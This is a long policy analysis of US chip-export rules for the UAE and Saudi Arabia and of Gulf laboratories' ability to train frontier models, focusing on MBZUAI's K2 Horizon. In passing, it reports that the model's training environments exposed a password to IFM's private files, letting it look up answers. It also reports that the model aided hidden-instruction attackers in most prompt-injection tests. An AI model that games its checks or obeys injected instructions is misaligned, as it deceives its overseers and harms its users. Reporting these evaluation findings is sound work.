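G42 and Core42 lose their license-free status on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as April 10, but the date in the rule is April 6. An application goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and must decide within 30 days. The rule does not define "U.S. company", so G42 cannot tell from it how much of itself it would have to sell.

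Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company with mostly American investors, according to Just Security. On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new US entity, according to TNW's account of the story. Bloomberg's sources said G42 had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. A day earlier, *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that also cites Bloomberg, described exploratory talks with investors to raise billions of dollars. The two stories may describe the same talks.

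No sale, new US entity or extension appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months before the deadline.

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Today the government could probably order G42 to set aside its own machines for a national training run. If Americans owned a majority of G42, that order would need approval from a board that answers to American owners and has to obey US law everywhere. The UAE would have a steadier supply of chips but much less say over what they run.

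A new US entity could have a smaller effect if it owned only the imported chips. The rest of G42 would remain an Emirati company and keep its engineers.

### Security conditions

Neither the US nor the UAE government has published the conditions attached to G42's 2025 license. The Commerce Department called them "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the conditions.

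G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the company built it to meet the license conditions and to show that no chips were being diverted, above all to China. The US State Department described it as operational in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The statement is some evidence that the system exists and that the US government accepts it, but it doesn't show which computing jobs the system would block.

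A second system would let American officials monitor the chips more directly. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", according to TNW. It would let US policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. A few weeks later, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its partners were "exploring" it. The system would not by itself let Washington stop a job, so Washington would rely on the threat of withholding future deliveries.

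The July rule weakened the legal basis for these arrangements, because the earlier conditions were attached to licenses that G42 no longer needs. Just Security gave the example of limits on remote access by Chinese companies, which ended with the old licenses.

BIS has since replaced that limit. Under the November 2026 rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centers that already sell more than that to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,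 to obtain a license.

The November rule applies to G42 as well, because BIS put it in Part 744 of the regulations and stated in July that a place on its approved list does not override the restrictions in that part. The rule has little effect on independent training, however, because it restricts Chinese customers. An Emirati company that trains its own model on its own chips does not break it.

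### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia received no equivalent of the July rule. It remains in group D:4, and the November 2026 rule restored a firm legal basis for that group's license requirement. Humain therefore needs a license for each purchase beyond the 35,000 chips that BIS approved in November 2025, and an American company needs one to install its own chips in the kingdom.

To win that first approval, Humain gave US officials detailed guarantees. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that, according to chief executive Tareq Amin, these included a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Microsoft would not invest in G42 until G42 removed its Huawei equipment, while Humain, a new company, only had to promise not to buy any.

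Humain received at least some of its licensed Nvidia chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them, according to Just Security. That is the clearest public example in either country of a government using new American chips through a company it owns.

Licenses restrict Saudi Arabia's growth more tightly than the UAE's, but Humain can still choose which jobs to run within the conditions. The licenses also give Washington regular opportunities to ask for more. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other states to seek the treatment the UAE received. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent.

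### How much each state could direct alone

The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE permits imports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW. Neither government has published how US and Emirati users will divide them. Just Security reported that G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier talks, which would be a fifth of the total. American companies would presumably take most of the rest.

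The 2025 licenses give a second estimate. If "several billion dollars" of chips for American customers means three to five billion, that is at least 40,000 to 65,000 chips at $76,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the first stage of Stargate UAE. That price includes the buildings, so the real number is probably higher. G42's 35,000 chips would then be at most 35 to 47 percent of the combined total, and less after adding the chips that American cloud companies already had in the country.

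Only part of G42's share is available for national use. If its first deliveries went into the cluster for OpenAI, as Peng Xiao's remark suggests, the government could redirect little more than G42's older machines. If G42 kept all of those deliveries, the share available for national use could approach half.

The UAE could direct perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the advanced AI chips on its territory without a US company's agreement, though the true figure could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly half. The main unknowns are how many chips have arrived since July, whether any went to government agencies, and what G42 has promised OpenAI.

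For Saudi Arabia the share is probably higher, because Humain owns and presumably runs its own Nvidia chips, and the large sites for American customers do not exist yet. The share is likely more than half, but could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly all. The estimate is uncertain partly because Humain might need its partners' consent to redirect the AMD systems that went live in August 2026. Those systems come from a joint venture of Humain, AMD and Cisco, whose first customer is the American video company Luma AI.

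If the announced projects go ahead, Saudi Arabia will host far more chips but have hardly any more at its own disposal, so the Saudi share will fall. Humain's October 2026 plan leaves 34 of its 84 MW for customers other than the unnamed American one. With the 500 MW site for xAI included, those 34 MW would be about 6 percent of the two projects' combined power.

The 35,000 chips that each country's national company could buy under the 2025 licenses have only about 6 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. No published figures show that G42 or any Emirati ministry has used the July rule to build a larger cluster of its own.

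## What Gulf laboratories can build

A country with chips but little skill at training models is capability-poor. The label fits Saudi Arabia better than the UAE, where two institutes have trained large models from scratch since 2023. But a frontier laboratory does more than train a good model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeat very large training runs and learn from the mistakes of each one. They use much of their compute for experiments that never reach the public. They train models on tasks that take hours, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. They also serve hundreds of millions of people and learn from their requests where a model fails.

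### Falcon and Jais

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, in September 2023. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. On most tests the model performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Falcon 180B therefore took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. No later Gulf model has come as close to the frontier in compute.

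TII then turned to small models. Its Falcon-H1 family, released in 2025, goes up to 34 billion parameters and combines the standard Transformer design with one called Mamba, which needs less memory for long texts. An Arabic version followed in 2026. These models suit companies that want to run AI on their own machines, but they provide little evidence of whether TII could still train a very large model.

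Jais is a series of Arabic models from MBZUAI, the US chipmaker Cerebras and Inception, a subsidiary of G42. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the developers trained the first Jais models themselves, with up to 30 billion parameters. They then adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Arabic, and later trained Jais 2 from scratch in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

In November 2026 Jais's developers again built on an existing model for Jais 3, this time K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI had released two months before. Abu Dhabi's Arabic models therefore no longer need an American base model. Further training on Arabic text raised the average score on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model's size.

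### From K2 Think to K2-V2

MBZUAI set up its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in May 2025, and IFM now does most of the UAE's large-scale training. Its first widely noticed model was K2 Think, released in September 2025, which Bordoloi (2025), in *A Small LLM K2 Think from the UAE Challenges Global Giants*, presented as a compact rival to the big Western systems. Its developers made the 32-billion-parameter model by post-training Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already pre-trained. K2 Think is therefore poor evidence that the UAE could train a model independently.

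K2-V2, from December 2025, is much better evidence. IFM trained the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 12.25 trillion tokens, then on another 2.7 trillion in a mid-training stage that taught it to handle long documents and to reason. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report, doesn't give the size of the Nvidia H200 cluster used, but each training step processed 1,200 sequences of text and each group of eight chips handled three of them, which implies 400 groups, or about 3,200 chips. In its developers' tests, K2-V2 beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the larger Qwen3-235B.

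In January 2026, G42, Cerebras and IFM released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2 instead of an Alibaba model. MBZUAI (2026) called it the first version to be open "from end-to-end", because the developers published the training data and methods along with the weights.

### How IFM trained K2 Horizon

On September 3, 2026, IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of the network into specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token. About 23.6 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so it needs far less compute than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

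The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate each model's compute from its active parameters and the number of tokens. The estimates below leave out reinforcement learning, failed attempts and small experiments.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | Up to 4,096 A100s |
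| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | About 3,200 H200s |
| K2 Horizon, largest | September 2026 | 375 billion (23.6 billion active) | 17 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | H200s |
| K2 Horizon, 32B | September 2026 | 32 billion | 24 trillion | 4.7 × 10^24 | H200s |
| K2 Horizon, all six | September 2026 | | | 9 × 10^24 | H200s |

The 32B model took nearly twice as much compute as the 375B model because it uses all of its parameters for every token. The six models together took less than half the compute estimated for GPT-4. The 35,000 chips that the US government licensed for G42 in 2025 could do the same amount of computation in about three days.

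The largest Emirati training runs have hardly grown in three years. Each used between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the same period, frontier training compute doubled every six months, growing about sixtyfold. Abu Dhabi's developers have become much better at using a few thousand chips, but no public record shows them using tens of thousands on one run.

### Learning from other models

IFM trained K2 Horizon partly on text written by other developers' models. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic. Much of the synthetic text came from GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI published in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The two models wrote solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS also generated 259 million programming tasks and solved many of them.

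IFM did not check most of these answers. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. Variety was the main difficulty, because a model asked for millions of programming problems tends to repeat itself. IFM gave each request a random combination of topic, real code, difficulty and style, then measured variety by how much a compression program could shrink the results, since repetitive text shrinks more.

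IFM chose K2 Horizon's design, started from random weights and ran the training itself, so this kind of data doesn't make the model a copy of another. But learning from stronger models is a way to follow the frontier, and it gives less evidence of whether a team could reach the frontier first.

### Large runs and experiments

IFM has now done repeated training runs, though they were small by frontier standards. The most useful evidence of its skill comes from the trouble it had with its largest model. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data, should fall steadily during training, but in the 375B run it often jumped. After a jump, the engineers could continue training, restart from the latest saved copy of the model, or restart from an earlier copy and repeat more of the training. They restarted from an earlier copy 40 times.

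One episode of unstable training lasted more than a thousand steps. Near step 199,555 the loss rose from about 0.9 to 18, and restarting from the latest checkpoint only reproduced the jump. The engineers went back to step 196,000 and got past that point, but new jumps followed. They restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times, then succeeded by going back to step 200,000. Software handled ordinary restarts automatically, but people decided how far to go back. Four of the five smaller models trained much more smoothly, and the 7B model was less stable than those four but more stable than the largest model.

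The institute also runs the kind of experiments frontier laboratories rely on. It tested learning rates, which set how much a model's weights change at each training step, on small models and derived a rule for the large ones. It tested mixtures of training data the same way, and forecast that the mixture performing best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion.

The most ambitious experiment was the 36B model, which introduced a new mixture-of-experts design for part of the network. IFM trained it on the same data as the 32B model, and it scored within a few points of that model on every published comparison with about a seventh as many active parameters. IFM could thus test a new idea in a full training run, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but a frontier laboratory has enough compute to run many such tests.

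### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

IFM's inexperience shows most clearly in reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* describes the work as the team's "first agentic post-training iteration", and it took 4.7 days. In agentic tasks, a model takes many steps on its own, such as searching the web or editing files.

IFM trained five copies of the 375B model as specialists in search, office work, use of software tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then combined their weights into one model in a few minutes. Training a single model in all five areas might have let it apply what it learned in one area to another, but progress in some areas can come at the expense of others, a problem the team left for later.

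The software was also new, and its first version could handle only about 1,024 attempts at once because the programs that coordinated them could not keep up with the AI chips. IFM wants a later version to support batches of at least 10,000. At one point, the simulated computers the model practiced on contained a password that also opened IFM's private files, so the model could look up the answers.

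The combined model did improve. IFM then trained it further on 330 billion tokens of worked examples, and the scores after each stage show how much each one contributed:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | After worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 59.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service at a bank) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
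| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |

On three of the four tests, the worked examples added more than the reinforcement learning did. On Terminal-Bench, the examples added 24 points and the reinforcement learning added 8. The examples came mainly from two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3. A large part of K2 Horizon's skill at agentic tasks therefore comes from other laboratories' reinforcement learning, which IFM acquired by training on their models' output. It is still unknown whether IFM could produce that skill alone.

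### Serving users

IFM itself does little large-scale deployment. Anyone can download K2 Horizon, and MBZUAI (2026) lists Compass, Cerebras, AWS and Nebius as the partners that offer it online. Companies that download a model rarely report back on where it fails, so IFM learns less from its users than a laboratory that runs its own chatbot does.

The model is also not ready for work in which it may encounter malicious instructions. IFM tested it on 40 tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in a web page, a file or a program's output, and it gave the attacker substantial help in 62.5 percent of them. Other open models share this weakness: Kimi K3 did so in 60 percent of the tasks and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in 45 percent. IFM advises users to keep a person in charge of important actions.

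### The distance to the frontier

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Its September 3 announcement, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reproduced, gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points, 30 more than its predecessor. Willison (2026) listed the scores of several other models in mid-August. Together with Kimi K3's score at its release in July, they make a comparison that probably uses the same version of the index:

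| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | United States | 52 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 52 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | UAE | 47 |
| K2 Horizon's predecessor | UAE | 17 |

Kimi K3 ranked third when it came out, behind two models with closed weights. At its release, K2 Horizon was therefore at least ten points behind the best model in the world. Artificial Analysis has since updated its index, and its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* now gives the model 31 points, which is not comparable with the earlier 47.

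Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, the smallest model in the table at 27 billion parameters, outscored IFM's 32B and 375B K2 Horizon models. It scored 79.8 on Terminal-Bench, against 62.6 for the 32B model and 70.2 for the 375B model. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 33.9, against 25.2 and 32.0. Alibaba presumably has better data, better post-training or both, and IFM could not make up for that just by using more chips.

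The gap also varies by task. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of work across many software tools, the 375B model scored 65.3, ahead of GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it scored 8.6, against 20.9 for GLM-5.2 and 22.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. K2 Horizon does best on tasks a model can learn from demonstrations of a procedure and worst on tasks that require reasoning through an unfamiliar problem.

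Humanity's Last Exam allows a rough estimate of how many months K2 Horizon trailed the US frontier when it came out. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25 percent without tools in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 37 percent in November 2025. K2 Horizon's 32 percent falls between them, which puts it about ten months behind. The gap would be shorter on tool use and longer on physics, so a range of six to fifteen months is reasonable.

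K2 Horizon was closer to the best Chinese models. Kimi K3 came out seven weeks earlier and scored ten points higher, so K2 Horizon was at least two months behind and probably several more. IFM's main release since September has been Jais 3, which added Arabic rather than general ability. IFM's gap with the US frontier had therefore grown to a year or more by December 2026.

Still, a ten-month gap is small for a model trained with about a fortieth of the 10^26 FLOP that defined the frontier in 2024. IFM also gained 30 points in less than a year. Part of that progress came from published models, which let any competent follower advance faster than the leaders did, and the rest came from the team's skill at training models.

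### How Emirati is the K2 team?

*K2-Horizon* lists about 95 contributors, 77 of them core. Only 13 of those worked on the engineering and machine learning of pre-training, the part that would be hardest for an independent team to improvise.

IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI. The published list of contributors does not give their locations, but much of the leadership is in California. Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley laboratory, led K2 Horizon with Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president. When the institute launched, Middle East AI News described it as anchored by the Silicon Valley facility.

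Cerebras makes very large AI chips, but Gulf laboratories do not train all their models on them. G42 and Cerebras trained the first Jais models on a supercomputer they had built together in California, while IFM trained both K2-V2 and K2 Horizon on Nvidia chips. Cerebras helped release K2 Think V2, offers K2 Horizon to customers and is one of three organizations behind Jais 3. Its researchers also developed some of the rules IFM used to choose its training settings.

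The location of the Nvidia cluster is less clear. *K2-Horizon* describes the chips, the network and the software, but gives neither the country nor the number of chips. G42 received its first license for GB300s only weeks before K2-V2 was released, so the H200s that trained K2-V2 were probably outside the UAE, or in a US company's data center there. The K2 Horizon servers have the same configuration, which suggests that IFM used the same cluster or a similar one. IFM ran the simulated computers for reinforcement learning on Amazon's cloud.

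K2 Horizon is Emirati for purposes of prestige or industrial policy, because an Abu Dhabi university owns the project and decides what to build. But the UAE could repeat only part of the work with the people and machines under its own authority, so the model is only partly domestic as a measure of the country's ability to train models independently.

IFM partly makes up for this by having published 380 saved copies of the models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code. Engineers in Abu Dhabi could use these to rebuild K2 Horizon without help from anyone in California. They would also have a record of what went wrong, although the logs record when somebody went back to an earlier copy but not always why. Rebuilding a known model is much easier than designing the next one. K2 Horizon is strong evidence that the UAE can pay for and organize a capable team,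 but weaker evidence that such a team lives there.

### Saudi Arabia's model builders

Saudi Arabia has a model-building team, but its public record is much more limited. Its main model is ALLaM, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, began and Humain took over in 2025. The first versions, from 2024, had up to 70 billion parameters. The developers trained only a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch and made the larger ones by teaching Arabic to Meta's Llama 2. *Jais 3* summarizes ALLaM's training methods as a larger vocabulary, training in two languages and adjustment to human preferences, which are mostly ways to adapt an existing model.

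In August 2025 Humain launched Humain Chat, a chatbot that runs on a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model. Unlike IFM, Humain now has its own product that collects requests from ordinary users. The launch also means that Humain has staff who can prepare data, post-train a model and keep it running.

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia have similar experience. In 2023 they worked with Chinese colleagues on AceGPT, another Arabic adaptation of Llama 2.

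None of these projects shows a Saudi team training a model from scratch on thousands of chips. Humain does not appear to have published anything like the K2 reports, which describe the chips, tokens, failures and intermediate results of a large run. It may have done more than it has disclosed, since companies have less reason than universities to publish. But nothing public suggests that a Saudi laboratory has trained a general model close to K2 Horizon's level. The UAE now also has an Arabic model with 375 billion parameters.

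Humain would therefore have to recruit many of the people it needs before it could train a large model on its own chips, while IFM already employs people who have recently trained one.

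## What a frontier model needs besides chips

Humain and the Emirati institutes can afford almost anything a frontier laboratory buys. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026) put the sovereign wealth of the Saudi, Emirati and Qatari ruling families at about $3.5 trillion. Training a frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). But even with money, a laboratory that can order training data within weeks may need years to assemble researchers who have trained a frontier model.

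### Senior researchers

The group that designs a model is small even at large companies. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), advises laboratories to keep it small. A model has one design and one mixture of data, so the people who choose them have to work closely together. Companies can much more easily enlarge the teams that gather data or write tests.

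DeepSeek's papers give an unusually full record of such a team. The first had 86 authors, according to Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*. Their *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, 2026) counted 356 people across seven main papers by June 2026, only 31 of whom appeared on all seven. MBZUAI's K2 Horizon team, with about 95 contributors, is similar in size to the team on DeepSeek's first paper.

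The big US companies employ thousands of people, but research is a small part of their hiring. It accounts for 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Research may account for a larger share of existing staff.

Zalayat reports that Saudi Arabia aims to train 100,000 specialists in AI and related fields by 2030. They would help the country use AI, but a frontier laboratory needs a few dozen people who have already made the main decisions on a very large training run. Courses do not provide that experience, which comes from working on such runs.

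The Gulf states can match American salaries. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But senior researchers also choose an employer for its colleagues, its chips and the chance to work on the best model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, identifies only a small group of senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among the roughly 320 employees of Reflection AI, a US start-up. It cites non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months as one reason why rich new laboratories add senior staff slowly. These clauses matter more for people who leave Google DeepMind in London, because California law voids them.

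China has trained many of its own AI researchers. Of the DeepSeek researchers whose affiliations are known, 53.5 percent had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But this approach depends on a very large university system, and it was less important among DeepSeek's 31 core members, only 10 of whom had never worked or studied outside China.

*From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) recommends that the Gulf states pool talent from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. This would widen the supply of engineers, though probably few people in those countries have worked on a frontier training run. Zalayat describes the Gulf's shortage of skilled people as acute and warns that imported experts may leave in a crisis. The UAE has a working team, but much of the team's leadership is in California. Saudi Arabia would have to recruit most of its team.

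### Methods that nobody has published

Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped publishing detailed papers on their designs about two years earlier. Their knowledge now spreads mostly through hiring and conversation. Heim called new ideas "compute multipliers" because a better method produces a stronger model with the same chips.

DeepSeek still publishes, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains a good example of such a method. In a standard network, each layer adds its result to a running signal. A newer design, hyper-connections, keeps several copies of the signal and learns how to mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many of these layers, because small increases in the signal compound. If each mixing step enlarges the signal by 5 percent, it grows about nineteenfold over 60 layers.

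DeepSeek solved this by requiring that the table of mixing weights contain no negative numbers and that every row and column add up to one. A table like that can only average the copies, so the signal cannot grow. A competent team can copy this method from the paper in days, but without the paper it would have had to discover the problem in its own failed runs and then solve it.

A comparison with the UAE also shows the value of good methods. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens with 13 billion active parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model. Yet DeepSeek released V4-Flash more than four months earlier, and it was good enough that MBZUAI's engineers used its answers to train K2 Horizon. DeepSeek may have spent more on reinforcement learning, which this estimate leaves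 out, but much of the difference must come from methods and data.

Unpublished methods do leak, or others rebuild them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI suggests that news of a success helps rivals decide where to put their effort. But someone who learns a method on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps working during that time.

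When ChinaTalk interviewed Heim and the chip historian Chris Miller together, Miller asked whether such methods are like recipes or depend on skills that people learn only by practice. Heim thought practical skill mattered less in AI than in chip manufacturing, because AI is a younger field. If so, a Gulf laboratory could acquire the methods by hiring a few experienced people. That is another reason why the few dozen senior researchers are the scarcest input.

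### Engineers who keep large clusters running

In a large training run the chips work in sync, so one failure can stop all of them. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) lists causes including manufacturing defects, loose connections, wrong settings, worn memory chips and random single-bit flips. Each is rare on any one chip but frequent across tens of thousands.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 3,200 chips would run for about 16 hours between interruptions, one of 35,000 chips for an hour and a half, and one of 100,000 chips for half an hour. If each interruption stopped training for 15 minutes, the 3,200-chip cluster would lose under 2 percent of its time, the 35,000-chip cluster about 15 percent, and the 100,000-chip cluster a third.

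Good engineers reduce the losses from machine failures by writing software that detects a faulty machine, replaces it with a spare and restarts the run from a recent copy of the model. xAI built its own system for this. Buying such software only partly solves the problem, because engineers have to adapt it to each cluster and cannot test it properly on a small one.

The UAE will soon host a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, but OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. Their staff will gain most of the experience of running it unless G42's engineers work alongside them. MBZUAI's team has practiced on about 3,200 chips. Humain presumably operates its own machines, so its engineers learn from them, but the next phase it has announced has only about 6,000 Nvidia chips.

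### Data and practice tasks for post-training

Post-training needs worked examples and environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a computer with files and a web browser, together with a task and a program that checks whether the model completed it. If the check is weak, the model learns to pass it without doing the task, so each environment needs careful testing.

Reinforcement learning runs have become much larger since 2024. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran reinforcement learning on 200,000 chips, with over ten times the compute it had used before. It also had to collect tasks with checkable answers in many new subjects, because its earlier tasks were mostly in mathematics and coding.

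In a smaller project, Ai2 post-trained Tülu 3, an open model, from mid-July to November 21, 2024. The team had more than 20 authors, used 100 to 600 chips continuously, and tested about 1,000 model versions, including rivals'. Lambert estimates that two to four engineers could apply the same techniques afterwards. He thinks advancing the frontier takes about ten times the resources needed to repeat work that others have documented well.

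Money buys training data faster than any other input. Specialist companies, mostly American, sell examples written by experts and ready-made environments. A laboratory can also train on a stronger model's output, as MBZUAI did. Epoch AI estimates that this could reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold, and that 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1 model. MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

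Learning from another model has limits. Small models absorb less, and the owner of the strongest model can restrict access to it. Lambert also argues, in a passage Epoch AI cites, that broad reasoning skill needs large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field with reinforcement learning, then trains one model to combine them. The combined model writes its own answers, and DeepSeek uses the specialists' predictions to correct it. MBZUAI's team averaged its specialists' weights instead. DeepSeek's method needs more compute and software, and the UAE has not yet shown that it can use it.

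### Chips for experiments

The final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share for three companies. For the two Chinese ones, they took total spending from stock exchange filings and estimated the cost of training the released models from the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the rental price.

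| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. If a final run would occupy a cluster for one month, these shares imply that all the work, including the final run, would occupy it for four to ten months.

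A follower should need fewer experiments, since it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Without its video model, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the figures don't support a plan that provides compute only for the final run.

Experiments are the only item on this list that more chips would directly address, and the UAE in particular may soon have those chips. A laboratory still has to choose well how to use them. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, its larger V4 model, with about 10^25 FLOP by the same rule of thumb. MBZUAI used nearly as much on all six K2 Horizon models together, and the best of them scored six points lower on the Intelligence Index. Lambert lists releasing too many models at once as a common way for high-priority projects to fail. The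 smaller K2 models were useful as experiments, but one large model would probably have come closer to the frontier.

### How long newcomers have taken

Since 2023, a few organizations have started from scratch and built near-frontier models, meaning models within about six months of the best public one. Others have tried with less success.

| Developer | Start | Result | Time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
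| xAI | July 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024: near the frontier | 13 months | About 15,000 H100s |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025: near the frontier | 18 months | 2,048 H800s for the underlying model |
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025: ahead on several tests | 24 months | 200,000 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024: about a year behind | 10 months | Not published |
| Meta | Existing laboratory | Llama 4, April 2025: disappointing | | About 100,000 H100s |
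| South Korea | August 2025 | Three teams through the first round, January 2026 | 5 months | Varied by team |

Elon Musk launched xAI with staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto, according to McBride (2023). Its first model, Grok-1, came out four months later and scored 73 percent on a test of general knowledge, against 86 percent for GPT-4. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 users' votes ranked Grok-2 among the most capable models. xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 chips that September and passed 200,000 in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It released Grok 4 in July, and a version of that model was the first to score above 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

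xAI then lost its founding team. By late March 2026 all 11 co-founders whom Musk had recruited had reportedly left, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around", as Fortune (2026) reported, and began to rebuild it.

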